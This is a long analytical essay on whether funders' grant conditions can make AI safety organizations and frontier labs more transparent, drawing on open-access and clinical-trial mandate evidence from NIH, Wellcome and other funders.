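# Can grant conditions make AI safety organizations and labs more transparent?

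## What a grant condition is and when a grantee has reason to obey it

A grant condition is a duty that a funder writes into a funding agreement and the recipient accepts in return for the money. A condition that a funder applies as standing policy to all its grantees, or to a whole class of them, is a funder mandate. Funders of science and charity have used both for decades to make grantees more open. Some require open access, which means that anyone can read the research papers free online. Some require trial registration, which means that researchers enter a clinical trial's plan in a public registry, ideally before the first participant enrols. Others require a data availability statement, a passage in a paper on whether and where readers can obtain its data. Charitable funders have more often asked to see accounts.

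Funders who want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence could use the same instrument with AI safety organizations and frontier labs. An AI safety organization is a non-profit, academic group or institute whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders have reasons to want to know more about both. There appears to be no controlled test of disclosure conditions in AI, so the case for them has to rest on evidence from science and charity, and on how far AI resembles those fields.

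### Conditions, laws, journal rules, pledges and ratings

US accountants use the word "condition" more narrowly than grantmakers do. According to VSCPA, the Virginia society of certified public accountants, a 2018 update to the US accounting standards treats a donation as conditional only if the agreement contains both a barrier the recipient must clear and a right of return, which lets the donor take back or withhold the money if the recipient fails. (A restriction, which people often confuse with a condition, only limits what the recipient may spend the money on.) By that test, a grantee's promise to publish its data is not a condition if breaking it has no consequence for the money. Funders write such clauses anyway, and the broad definition above includes them. But the accountants' distinction is useful because a grantee has a much weaker reason to keep a promise when breaking it doesn't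 put the money at risk.

The simplest way to give a grantee a financial reason to keep a promise is a holdback, a part of the grant that the funder pays only after the grantee has made the required disclosure. Large AI safety grants already include similar conditional payments, though for other purposes. Resolution, a new alignment research organization, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.

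A grant condition binds only those who took the money, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing some of that money. A law binds everyone within its scope, whoever pays them, and the state can punish a breach. In the US rules for federal grants, eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* lists statutes and regulations separately from the "terms and conditions of the Federal award" as things a recipient can fail to comply with. A university can therefore break the terms of its award without breaking any statute.

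A journal enforces its rules by controlling publication instead of money. The editor can refuse a paper whose authors won't share their data, but this threat is weak once the paper is published and doesn't apply to work that nobody submits. With a voluntary pledge, the organization sets its own terms and can change them. For example, Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, commits in *Funders* to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. That is a pledge, unless a funder has also written it into a grant. An outside rater can score an organization on what it discloses without anyone's agreement, and hopes that a poor score will embarrass it.

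The same duty can come from several of these sources at once. If a statute, a journal and a funder all require a researcher to register a trial, a high registration rate is poor evidence that the funder's condition caused the registrations. This problem recurs throughout the evidence from science.

### Disclosure is not yet transparency

Disclosure means making a particular piece of information available to others. An organization is transparent when outsiders can learn what they need to judge it. Disclosure may or may not make an organization transparent.

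The gap can arise without bad faith. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and is by far the largest funder of AI safety work, publishes a database of its grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform for public grantmaking, compares that database with Coefficient's other announcements. As of November 1, 2026, the database lacked the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for the technical research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total about $240 million, roughly as much as the database showed for all of 2026 in Coefficient's main AI fund. Coefficient named all three grants in a public post, and some of the difference is probably delay, since it keeps adding back-dated grants. Still, anyone who relied on the database alone would have badly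 misjudged where the money was going, and it took a third party with spare time to compare the database with the announcements.

If a donor had required Coefficient to "maintain a public database of grants", the database would have met that wording. This is formal compliance, which means meeting the wording of a condition without giving outsiders the information it was meant to release. It can be deliberate or result from a badly drafted condition, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

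Who receives the information also matters. Grantees routinely report their spending and results to their funders, so a funder can learn a great deal that nobody else does. These reports help the funder decide whether to keep paying. Public disclosure also lets rival researchers, journalists, regulators and other donors check the work, but it is a greater burden on the grantee, which can't choose its readers. A condition that says only "the grantee shall disclose" doesn't specify whether the grantee must disclose to the funder or to the public.

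### What a funder might ask an AI organization to disclose

The easiest request is for a grantee to disclose its sources of money. Epoch AI's page, for example, lists donations of $70,000 or more by donor and date, nearly always with the sum, such as $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A reader can add up the listed sums and find that about 96% of that money came from Coefficient, which a general statement of independence would not reveal.

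Contracts with companies are more delicate, because many AI safety organizations test or study the products of firms that also pay them. Epoch AI lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic by year and subject, such as building a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. It doesn't disclose how much each company paid, and it may leave out contracts under $30,000. Readers can therefore see that a company was a client, but not whether its payments were a significant part of Epoch AI's budget.

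A funder might also want methods and data, meaning the code, prompts and raw model outputs that another group would need to repeat an evaluation. It might want negative results, such as a safety technique that failed or an experiment that found nothing. Researchers in every field have little incentive to write these up, and leaving them out makes the published successes look better than they are. The funder might also want reports of incidents such as security breaches, leaked data, or an AI agent getting out of its test environment. A donor list takes a few hours to compile, but an incident report can bring lawsuits or lose the grantee a client, and a careless one can show others how to repeat the breach. If the grant covers all these requests with a single clause on "transparency", the grantee will probably provide the donor list and little else.

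### Who pays whom

Most of the money for AI safety work comes from a few philanthropic sources. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's rough 2026 estimates for thirteen funders add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting, so Coefficient accounts for more than half. The next largest are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Governments and companies also fund this work. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund called the Alignment Project, which has reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.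 OpenAI, a frontier lab, announced a $7.5 million grant to the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

Frontier labs get their money from investors and customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from SoftBank, NVIDIA and Amazon. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public and, at the same time, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026). It also reported $17.0 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its revenue matches Coefficient's $1 billion for the year in under six days.

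### A simple model of the grantee's choice

Suppose a grantee has signed an agreement that requires it to disclose something. It has the money, or most of it, and the moment to disclose has come. A simple model is that it discloses when

C ≤ p × L + B

where C is the cost of disclosing, p the chance that the funder notices a failure to disclose and acts on it, L what the grantee would then lose, and B the grantee's own benefit from disclosing. The product p × L is the expected loss from staying silent. The model assumes a grantee that weighs everything in money, has a fair idea of p and doesn't mind risk. Real people also keep promises because they made them. One can count that in B, at the price of making B hard to measure.

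C covers staff time, but also any advantage over rivals that the grantee gives up, and embarrassment.

The chance p has two parts, and funders tend to think about only one of them. Somebody has to look for a breach and notice it, and the funder has to be willing to act against an organization it chose and probably likes, whose work it wants to see finished. Even the US government, which has detailed rules, leaves the decision to act to the agency's discretion. Under the federal rule in eCFR, an agency "may" first impose specific conditions on a recipient that fails to comply, and only if it decides that these can't fix the problem "may" it withhold payments or take other steps. A private funder has no such rules and often few staff. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth, and has cut the approvals for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator.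 That is a sensible way to move money quickly, but it probably also makes it less likely that anybody checks two years later whether a grantee posted its data.

How large L can get depends first on what the funder can do. FEMA's *Remedies for Noncompliance*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, lists the usual federal options. An agency can temporarily withhold cash, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or end the award, start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards, or withhold further awards for the project. The effects range from minor inconvenience to the closure of the organization.

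L also depends on the grantee's alternatives. An organization's dependence on a funder is how much of what it needs comes from that funder and could not easily be replaced. Resolution will start with Coefficient as its only funder, so Coefficient could threaten everything it does. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the safety research group FAR.AI, including Coefficient, so any one of them could hurt FAR.AI less than Coefficient could hurt Resolution.

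An organization that publishes its methods may gain readers, credibility and other donors, all of which count toward B. If B alone exceeds C, the organization would have disclosed without the condition, and a funder would be wrong to count the disclosure as a success of the condition.

Two invented cases show how the parts interact. The sums are realistic, since Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research gave an expected range of $50,000 to $5 million for typical grants. In both cases, a small research group has promised to publish the code and logs behind a study. Cleaning them up would cost $30,000 in staff time, and the group expects to gain nothing from it, so C = $30,000 and B = 0.

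In an invented holdback case, the funder keeps back $100,000 until the files are public. It checks for them when it decides whether to pay, so p is high, say 0.9. The expected loss from silence is 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000, three times the cost of disclosing, so the group discloses.

*The renewal (invented).* The funder has paid in full and warned in the agreement that it will consider disclosure when the group applies for a $1 million renewal, which is ten times as much money. But nobody is assigned to check, and the group estimates a 0.02 chance that the funder will notice and refuse. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000, which is less than $30,000, so the group does not disclose.

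The smaller sum gives the grantee more reason to comply because the funder keeps it by default, without having to remember the condition or confront anyone. The result for the renewal should be treated with caution, though, because it depends on a guess about p, which is small. The break-even point is p = 0.03, and a funder that checked one grantee in twenty and refused to renew those in breach would exceed it. The grantee's dependence on the funder can change the result just as much. If the grantee could raise $800,000 of the lost renewal elsewhere, L would fall to $200,000 and the expected loss to $4,000, and p would have to reach 0.15 before the grantee had reason to comply.

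The model also treats disclosure as a yes-or-no choice, which is its worst simplification. Suppose that in the holdback case the funder releases the $100,000 as soon as it receives a link, without opening it. The group can post a folder of unlabelled files for perhaps $1,000 and collect the money. The holdback still gives the group a reason to comply, as the arithmetic predicts, but complying now only requires sending a link. A grantee under pressure will do whatever the funder checks, so a funder that raises L without improving the check may only get more compliance of this kind.

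So a high rate of obedience doesn't establish that a condition worked. Evidence about grant conditions has to cover three things. The first is compliance, which researchers express as a compliance rate, the share of grantees, or of their outputs, that did what the condition required. A funder that counts only the grantees who sent in a report will get an inflated rate. The second is real information, meaning something an outsider could use to check a result or judge an organization. The third is spillover, a change the condition causes in the behaviour of people or organizations that the funder does not pay, as when a whole field starts sharing data because its largest funder insisted. Philanthropic grants barely reach frontier labs, so spillover may be most of what a grant condition could achieve there.

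## Four views on what grant conditions can do

Researchers, funders and campaigners have argued about grant conditions for more than twenty years, mostly over scientific papers and data, and few of them had AI in mind. Of the four views below, only the case for regulating companies comes mainly from people who study AI. The other three come from science, auditing and charity, along with a few forum posts about AI safety grants.

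### Conditions work when funders check them

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, was one of the earliest campaigners for open access. He wanted researchers to deposit the final draft of every paper in their university's repository, a free online archive. In *The Double-Meaning of (Open Access) "Mandate"* (2009), he wrote of such policies, "Requirements work, requests don't." His main example was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The NIH first only asked its grantees to deposit their papers, which Harnad called a "total failure", and then required them to.

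Harnad also cited surveys in which more than 80% of authors said they would willingly comply with a mandate. He said they hadn't already deposited their papers because they feared breaking copyright law or offending a journal, and because depositing always came last on a busy person's list. A mandate helps by giving authors official backing and making the task a priority. In the model from the previous section, it lowers the cost C of disclosing, whether or not the funder punishes anyone. Similarly, a small group that tests a company's AI models may find it awkward to insist on naming its client, but much less awkward if its funder requires this of every grantee.

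But this argument only covers things grantees would be content to disclose. Harnad thought open papers bring their authors more readers and citations, which academic careers depend on. An organization that reports its own security breach gets no such reward.

His position on penalties hardened. In 2009 he wrote that mandates needed monitoring but no penalties. By 2012, in *The Importance of Repository EC- (OpenAire) and RCUK-Compliance Tags*, a message to the people who build and run repositories, he asked for "swift feedback and consequences in case of non-compliance". He wanted universities to check deposits continuously against the date on which a journal accepted each paper, because a check every four to six years would come too late to matter. In 2017 he repeated in *Rationale for Requiring Immediate Deposit Upon Acceptance* and other blog posts that breaches should have consequences,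 but said small ones would be enough because the policy requires only a few keystrokes per paper. He expected that the checks could become less frequent once depositing was a habit.

His cleverest suggestion is that universities should count only deposited papers when they evaluate researchers. Like a holdback, this rule works without anyone having to look for breaches, because an author who doesn't deposit a paper gets no credit for it.

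Clinical trials need a tougher version of the view, because the people who run a trial may prefer that nobody sees the result. About half of trials went unreported, often because the results were negative, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) press release covered by Intellectual Property Watch (2017). Doctors who see only the published half get a misleading picture of a drug's risks and benefits. The press release announced that major funders, including the Gates Foundation, had pledged in a joint statement to set deadlines for registering trials and publishing results, and to monitor compliance with the registration requirements. Marie-Paule Kieny, then an assistant director-general of WHO, said there would be "no more excuses", according to UN News' *Industry leaders agree to implement UN agency's standards on clinical trial reporting* (2017). Unreported results harm patients,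 who have no say in the grant, so the case for enforcement here doesn't depend on any benefit to the researcher.

However, the funders' statement was itself a voluntary pledge, and it is unclear who would hold a funder to it. A newer statement, the *Joint statement on strengthening clinical trials 2025*, has softer wording. Its signatories commit to changing their policies "to support and promote" registration and reporting, and to "working towards" publishing results within 12 months, as quoted by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency.

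Advocates of enforcement also have a gap in their evidence. In *Estimating Open Access Mandate Effectiveness* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Boivin and colleagues, including Harnad, found only a weak correlation between the strength of a university's mandate and the share of papers its researchers deposited. The correlation doubled when they revised their measure of strength, but they had revised it to fit the deposits, which would be expected to improve the correlation somewhat. *Do Open Access Mandates Work?* (Azadbakht, Radniecki and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the wider literature and found that openness had usually risen after a mandate, but that the studies couldn't establish that the mandate was the cause.

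An undated forum post, *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, proposes a very strict version for AI. Its author worries that donors can't tell real safety work from ordinary work under a safety label. Under the proposal, a third party would hold a lab's safety funding in escrow and release it only after the lab proved what its computers had been doing, using a cryptographic method that reveals nothing else. Sensors in the hardware would stop the payments within milliseconds of a breach, even if the funder was reluctant to act. But the author admits that the hardware is at an early stage. And a sensor could at best show that a lab used its chips as promised, which is little evidence that the safety research was any good.

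### Conditions mostly buy paperwork

Many research funders require a data management plan, in which applicants explain how they will store and share their data. Cameron Neylon's *Compliance Culture or Culture Change?* (2017) reviews funders' policies on these plans for a programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre. Neylon also interviewed funders, policy developers and providers of data infrastructure, who disagreed sharply about the plans. Some thought a compulsory plan was the only way to make researchers think about data at all. Others thought it taught researchers to do the minimum, and that by turning data sharing into a "tick-box" exercise it might even delay the change in habits that funders wanted.

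Neylon's account of how these policies develop suggests how a seemingly harmless form could do damage. A funder begins by announcing an aspiration, which hardly anyone acts on. It then requires a plan with each application. The plan often has little effect on the funding decision and nobody returns to it afterwards, so researchers learn to treat data sharing as another administrative task. When the funder decides to audit, the researchers haven't prepared their data and the funder lacks the systems and staff to check it. If this is right, starting with a weak condition may make a strong one harder to introduce later, because grantees may have spent years learning to ignore it.

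Neylon gives the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council as an example of a funder whose threat did get attention. The council held universities responsible instead of individual researchers, and a university that failed an audit risked losing all its council funding. In 2011 it told universities to have a roadmap by May 2012 and to comply with the policy by May 2015. Most did little until very late, when what Neylon calls "frantic scrabbling" began. He judges the approach "extremely effective" at changing institutions but warns that it may not produce the behaviour the council wanted from its scientists.

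People who hold this view would rather spend money helping grantees than policing them. Neylon notes that Australia had a reputation as a leader in data sharing although nobody directly monitored or enforced its national code. It had a national data service and well-connected institutions. Similarly, sharing was strongest in fields such as genomics and structural biology, where public archives often went back to the 1980s and 1990s. In the invented example of the group with untidy code and logs, a funder who agreed with Neylon might pay for the clean-up.

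This is sensible advice, but there is little evidence that conditions crowd out real change. Neylon found essentially no data on how many researchers complied with any of these policies, so the claim rests on what his interviewees believed. The archives are also ambiguous evidence, since geneticists may have built theirs because they already wanted to share.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has made the best-known general case against checking. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power worries that auditors can seldom watch the work itself, so they inspect records of it, and an organization can get better at keeping records without getting better at the work. His phrases have spread far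 beyond accounting, as his critic Josephine Maltby concedes in a reply, *There is no such thing as audit society*.

US federal grants provide some support for Power's worry. Agencies take money back over procedural faults but almost never withhold it when a grantee breaks its grant's substantive requirements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*. Procedural faults are easier to prove. A grantee that notices this pattern of enforcement will put its effort into procedure.

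The same problem would threaten the most relevant proposal for AI safety grants. In *Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?*, WillPearson (2025) points out that funders ask applicants what they will research and how they will spend the money, but not how they choose their projects, handle safety concerns or settle disagreements. He suggests that funders require grantees to document these things, and that the documents could become a shared library of objections and solutions. He notes that people running clinical trials, nuclear plants and space missions already keep such records, but adds that he hasn't worked in any of those fields.

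Pearson thinks the idea has become practical because language models can raise objections and draft the documents in minutes. That makes honest compliance easier, but it makes empty compliance easier by at least as much. A group could have a model write a plausible record of a disagreement that never took place, and a funder reading a hundred such records would struggle to pick it out. Pearson leaves the design open and asks researchers which formats would be useful and which merely annoying.

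### Companies need laws

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly rating of what major AI developers disclose. Its latest edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. It doesn't discuss grant conditions, and it leaves out non-profit and academic developers because their practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". Still, its explanation of why companies don't disclose information is the best available argument that a philanthropist's conditions would fail with a frontier lab.

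The researchers argue that companies mostly disclose what helps them sell or protects them. Good results on capability tests attract customers, while a report on risks may help someone sue. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than the rest, perhaps because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks and so has more reason than an ordinary consumer to ask how the developer made it. Five of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have nothing to gain from a high one.

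If so, a company will withhold information when doing so benefits it and no customer objects. The index found the industry most opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how this use affects society. For many of these topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency, and they say this "warrants consideration" of policy intervention. Their public summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), uses stronger language, calling these areas "ripe for policy intervention". California and the European Union have already passed laws that require some transparency about the risks of frontier AI.

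A reader who replied to the escrow proposal applied the same reasoning to grants. The reader pointed out that frontier labs pay for their own safety work out of revenue, so a gate on philanthropic grants "wouldn't touch the actual capital flows we'd care about". The reader thought technical checks on computing power were very promising, but as a tool for governments.

Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that companies respond to pressure even without a law. Eight of the 13 now disclose how they protect their models from theft, and the researchers credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. But the pressure seems unreliable. Only 7 companies agreed to submit a report for the 2025 edition, down from 14 the year before. The average score also fell, although the researchers had changed most of the criteria.

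Laws can also produce paperwork instead of transparency. A company's lawyers can satisfy the wording of a statute just as a grantee can satisfy the wording of a grant, and the lawyers are probably better at it. A law has wider reach than a grant condition, but it would still need a regulator who reads what companies file.

### Leave disclosure to the grantee

Supporters of trust-based philanthropy, a movement among charitable foundations, want to give grantees long-term, unrestricted money and demand much less paperwork. They argue that the people doing the work know better than a funder what information is useful and how hard it is to produce. They also argue that reporting requirements are unnecessary for a well-chosen grantee and won't make up for a bad choice. They make this case mainly about charities that provide services, where writing reports takes time away from helping people.

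The grantmaker EA Funds, whose Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI risk, acted on a similar view in 2021. It had been publishing reports on its grants, but *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced that applicants could decline to appear in them. Several people had told the fund that they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some might, for example, worry about future employers or need money for mental health support. Abergal judged that "the benefits to funding more people outweigh the costs to transparency".

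This exposes a gap in the previous section's model, which starts after the grantee has signed and so leaves out how a condition affects who signs. A funder could reach 100% compliance because everyone who objected to disclosure had stayed away, and those people might have done the best work. The fund seems to have thought that this mattered most for individuals and newcomers. Declining a report would "very rarely" affect their chances, but it might slightly reduce an established organization's.

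Some donors were unhappy. One said he would be sceptical of grants for mental health support and could no longer tell whether the fund made any. He suggested publishing totals for each type of grant without names, and abergal liked the idea. In 2022 the fund's new head responded to similar concerns by saying that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. Another reader then pointed out that a charity adviser was recommending the funds to "most people", who can't assess those managers. This is a serious problem for the whole view. Trust may be a reasonable substitute for disclosure when a funder knows the grantee well, but members of the public usually don't have that knowledge.

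In AI, a second reason to leave the decision to the grantee is that some findings are dangerous. A group that discovers a reliable way around a model's safeguards could help criminals by publishing the details, and a funder can't foresee every such case when it writes the condition. The group is close enough to the work to recognize the danger. But disclosure would also embarrass the group, so outsiders have some reason to doubt its claim that a result is too dangerous to release.

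Harnad's design for repositories suggests a compromise, although he was thinking about copyright. He wanted authors to deposit every paper immediately, but would let them keep their deposits closed to readers. An AI funder could likewise require a grantee to deposit a sensitive result with someone trustworthy. The result would stay private, but the grantee couldn't later deny that it existed.

### Complaints about the funders themselves

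The donors who objected to EA Funds' change wanted the funder to tell them where their own money went. Rejected applicants complain instead that the large AI safety funders publish general considerations at most, seldom score proposals against them, and send rejection letters too vague to learn from. Grantmakers have answered that formal targets would tempt applicants to chase numbers, and that nobody can estimate the value of this work precisely enough to score it.

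A funder's secrecy makes grant conditions harder to administer, though it doesn't show that grantees should be secretive. If a funder has never written down what it values, it will struggle to write a condition that anyone can check, and grantees will have to guess whether a breach would count against them. A funder that demands openness from its grantees while keeping its own decisions private will probably also cause some resentment.

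Funders can also influence grantees informally. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes how a grantmaker can reshape a proposal before approving it, for instance by giving the applicant feedback. A grantmaker could also ask then for the release of a dataset. This may well work better than a standard clause, because the grantmaker can fit the request to the project. But outsiders would never learn of the request, so they couldn't tell whether the grantee had kept its word.

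### Where the views part

Some of these views are compatible. Someone who thinks only a law will make OpenAI more transparent may also think Harnad was right about universities. People who hold the four views disagree on five points, and evidence could help resolve most of them.

1. Does enforcement matter most, or support? If Harnad is right, disclosure should rise when a funder starts to withhold money, even if it offers no new help. If Neylon's more sceptical interviewees are right, most of the gain should come from archives, staff and money for preparing data.
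2. Do the disclosures inform anyone? Counting documents can't settle this. Somebody has to open the files and try to use them.
3. Do norms spread beyond the people who are paid? In 2016 Harnad predicted that if the European Union adopted the right mandate for its own papers, there was "a good chance" that the rest of the world would match it. Critics of compliance culture would expect researchers to do the minimum and drop the practice when nobody requires it. The test is what happens among researchers whom the funder doesn't pay.
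4. How much can the funder withhold? The UK council could threaten all the money it gave a university. A philanthropist who offers a small grant to a frontier lab can threaten very little. Results from one setting will mislead in the other unless the grantees' dependence is similar.
5. What should stay private, and who should decide? This is partly a question of values, since people can agree on the risks of publishing a result and still disagree about how much risk to accept. But evidence could show how often grantees who plead danger or privacy are really avoiding embarrassment.

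## Open access to papers: compliance rose when money was withheld

Open access offers unusually good evidence on whether enforcement matters, because one large funder tried three levels of pressure on the same kind of grantee. NIH, Harnad's main example, first asked researchers to deposit their papers in PubMed Central, its free online archive, then required them to, and finally delayed the grants of those who hadn't.

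### NIH asks, requires and then delays the money

NIH's request took effect in May 2005, and hardly any authors acted on it. In February 2006 NIH told Congress that about 4% were complying, according to *Is the NIH Mandate Working?* (Albanese, 2008). *Open access*, an article giving a commercial publisher's view, reported that authors had deposited 1,636 of the 43,000 eligible papers in the first eight months. That count excluded another 5,400 papers that journals had deposited automatically. NIH (2009) gave a much higher figure of 19% for the whole voluntary period, partly because it counted papers from all sources. The 19% is therefore the better measure of how many papers readers could get, but the 4% better reflects how authors responded to the request.

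Ignorance of the policy doesn't seem to have been the main reason for low compliance. In a survey that the publisher's article cites, 85% of NIH-funded authors had at least heard of the policy, though only 18% knew much about it. A fifth said they had meant to deposit their papers but hadn't got around to it, which fits Harnad's description of authors as busy.

In December 2007 Congress passed a law requiring NIH to make deposit compulsory. The requirement covered papers accepted for publication on or after April 7, 2008, and NIH made it a term of every award. Authors had to deposit a paper on acceptance, but public access could be delayed for up to 12 months after publication. NIH received 2,765 submissions that April, up from 1,198 a year earlier. David Lipman, the NIH official in charge of the archive, told Albanese that it was too early to calculate a compliance rate, but called 55–60%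 a "reasonable projection". NIH later put the rate for April to August at 56%. That was also an estimate, because NIH compared submissions with its own guess that its funding produces about 80,000 papers a year.

The early figures were probably a little high. Richard Poynder, a journalist who blogs about open access, confirmed with NIH that compliance was 49% at the end of 2008, 70% at the end of 2009 and 75% in 2012. A separate study, *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*, found 72.4% of the NIH-funded articles in its 2009 sample in the archive, so NIH doesn't appear to have inflated these figures.

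During these years NIH could have penalized grantees, but it mostly wrote them letters. When Poynder asked how many researchers it had punished, NIH answered that it didn't collect statistics on this. One of his readers was baffled that compliance was below 100%, and wrote that if a shop took his money to install an oven and then left it outside the front door, he would at least never pay that shop again.

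NIH's eventual penalty was milder than that. NIH pays for most research projects a year at a time. In *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012), it warned that from 2013 it would delay the next year's award if papers from the grant were missing from the archive. A progress report that listed a missing paper would trigger an automatic email, and NIH would then wait until the grantee showed that the paper complied or gave a good explanation, such as the death of its only author. This works much like a holdback, and the grantee could end the delay by depositing the paper.

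In May 2013 authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive, compared with an average of 5,100 a month in 2011–12, according to Price (2013), in *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts*. NIH didn't start delaying awards until July, so the threat was enough to make authors act. But some of them were clearing a backlog of old papers, and the peak didn't last. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research* gives monthly averages of 5,158 for 2012, 7,931 for 2013 and 7,057 for 2014. The 2014 average was still 37% above the 2012 level. By April 2014 the compliance rate had risen from 75% to 82%, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014). The University of Maryland told its researchers that, according to NIH, missing papers had delayed about 20% of these yearly awards.

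It is unclear how much of the 2013 jump was caused by withholding money. The law had been in force since 2008, so it can't explain the jump. But NIH introduced several aids along with the payment delays, including a publication list that showed each paper's status and a monitoring tool for universities. Some researchers may have deposited papers simply because they had learned which ones were missing.

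Help with submission also contributed to the rise after 2008. NIH let researchers delegate the task, and many publishers took it on. A director at the publisher Elsevier estimated, in a comment on Poynder's blog, that more than 60% of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers deposit for their authors. Universities helped too. Becker Library's *NIH Public Access Compliance* explains that librarians at Washington University in St. Louis run compliance reports, chase publishers and submit manuscripts for researchers. Publishers and librarians therefore did much of the work that NIH counted as compliance by grantees, as those who prefer support to policing would expect.

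The bigger gain also came before NIH withheld any money. Compliance rose by 56 percentage points, from 19% to 75%, under a requirement that NIH backed mainly with reminders. Delaying grant money then added 7 points by the following spring. That was more than a quarter of the 25 points that remained, and the researchers who still hadn't complied were presumably the hardest to persuade.

### Wellcome adds penalties to a rule that wasn't working

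The Wellcome Trust, a London charity that funds medical research, had required open access since 2006. Its requirement had no statute behind it, and compliance was lower than at NIH, reaching only 55% by March 2012. *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough on Open Access* (Price, 2012) quotes Robert Kiley, the trust's head of digital services, calling that rate "simply not acceptable". So a requirement without penalties doesn't reliably get a funder to 75% compliance.

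Poynder suggested that NIH did better because it was larger, pressed its grantees harder to comply and let publishers keep papers closed for 12 months instead of six. Neylon offered another explanation in a comment. As far as he could tell, NIH's grantees couldn't list a paper in a grant report unless it was in the archive, although he hadn't seen this happen.

infoDOCKET's *Wellcome Trust Strengthens Its Open Access Policy* (2012) describes three penalties that Wellcome announced in June 2012. It would withhold the last payment on a grant until the researcher's university confirmed that all the papers complied. It would ignore non-compliant papers when judging a researcher's record in new applications, much as Harnad wanted universities to do. And it would not start a renewal or a new grant until the researcher's earlier Wellcome papers complied. The rules applied to papers from October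 2009 onward. The withheld payment was the final 10% of the grant's transferable funds, according to a blog at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM).

Over the next two years Wellcome's compliance rate rose from 55% to 69%, and in the second year Wellcome withheld 63 payments. The share of papers that broke the rule fell by just under a third, which is close to NIH's result. Neither funder would name the researchers it had penalized, according to a *Nature* story quoted in Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014). Outsiders therefore couldn't check how either funder chose whom to penalize.

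Wellcome's case is useful because Congress can't have caused the rise. But Britain's public research councils were tightening their own open access rules in the same period, and many of the same universities had to satisfy both funders' rules, so the councils may have contributed to the rise.

Grantees can also be penalized for someone else's failure when they don't control the disclosure. About 85% of the researchers who complied with Wellcome's rule did so through a journal that published the paper openly, usually for a fee that Wellcome paid. The journal was then supposed to deposit the paper and attach the right licence. Times Higher Education's *Wellcome criticises publishers over open access* reports an analysis of papers from 2014–15 funded by Wellcome and five other medical research bodies. More than half of those in Wiley's hybrid journals, which mix open and subscription articles,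 failed these requirements, as did 31% of those in Elsevier's. A researcher could do everything right and still be in breach, even after the fee was paid. An AI safety group that tests a company's model under a confidentiality agreement could easily end up in the same position.

### Comparing twelve funders

In 2018, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto, who study scientific publishing, published in *Nature* the first large comparison of compliance with funders' open access mandates. They identified more than 1.3 million papers covered by the mandates of 12 funders in North America and Europe. About two-thirds were free to read, according to Price (2018), in *New Article*, but the rate varied from around 90% for NIH and Wellcome to 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

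The 90% and NIH's 82% were calculated differently, so the gap between them doesn't simply show a rise in compliance. NIH counted papers that were in its own archive. *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (Wareham, 2018) explains that Larivière and Sugimoto counted any paper that was free to read, whether in an archive or on the journal's website. Journals were making more papers free anyway, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with NIH.

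Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Funders' open access mandates*, list four factors that the 2018 study linked to high compliance:

- The funder supports mainly health research.
- It monitors compliance and attaches financial consequences to breaches.
- It doesn't let authors delay the deposit, even if readers have to wait for access.
- It has a dedicated repository.

Medical researchers may be keener on open access than social scientists, in which case enforcement would explain little of NIH's 90% compliance rate. Compliance was indeed almost complete in biomedicine and lower in the social sciences, chemistry and engineering.

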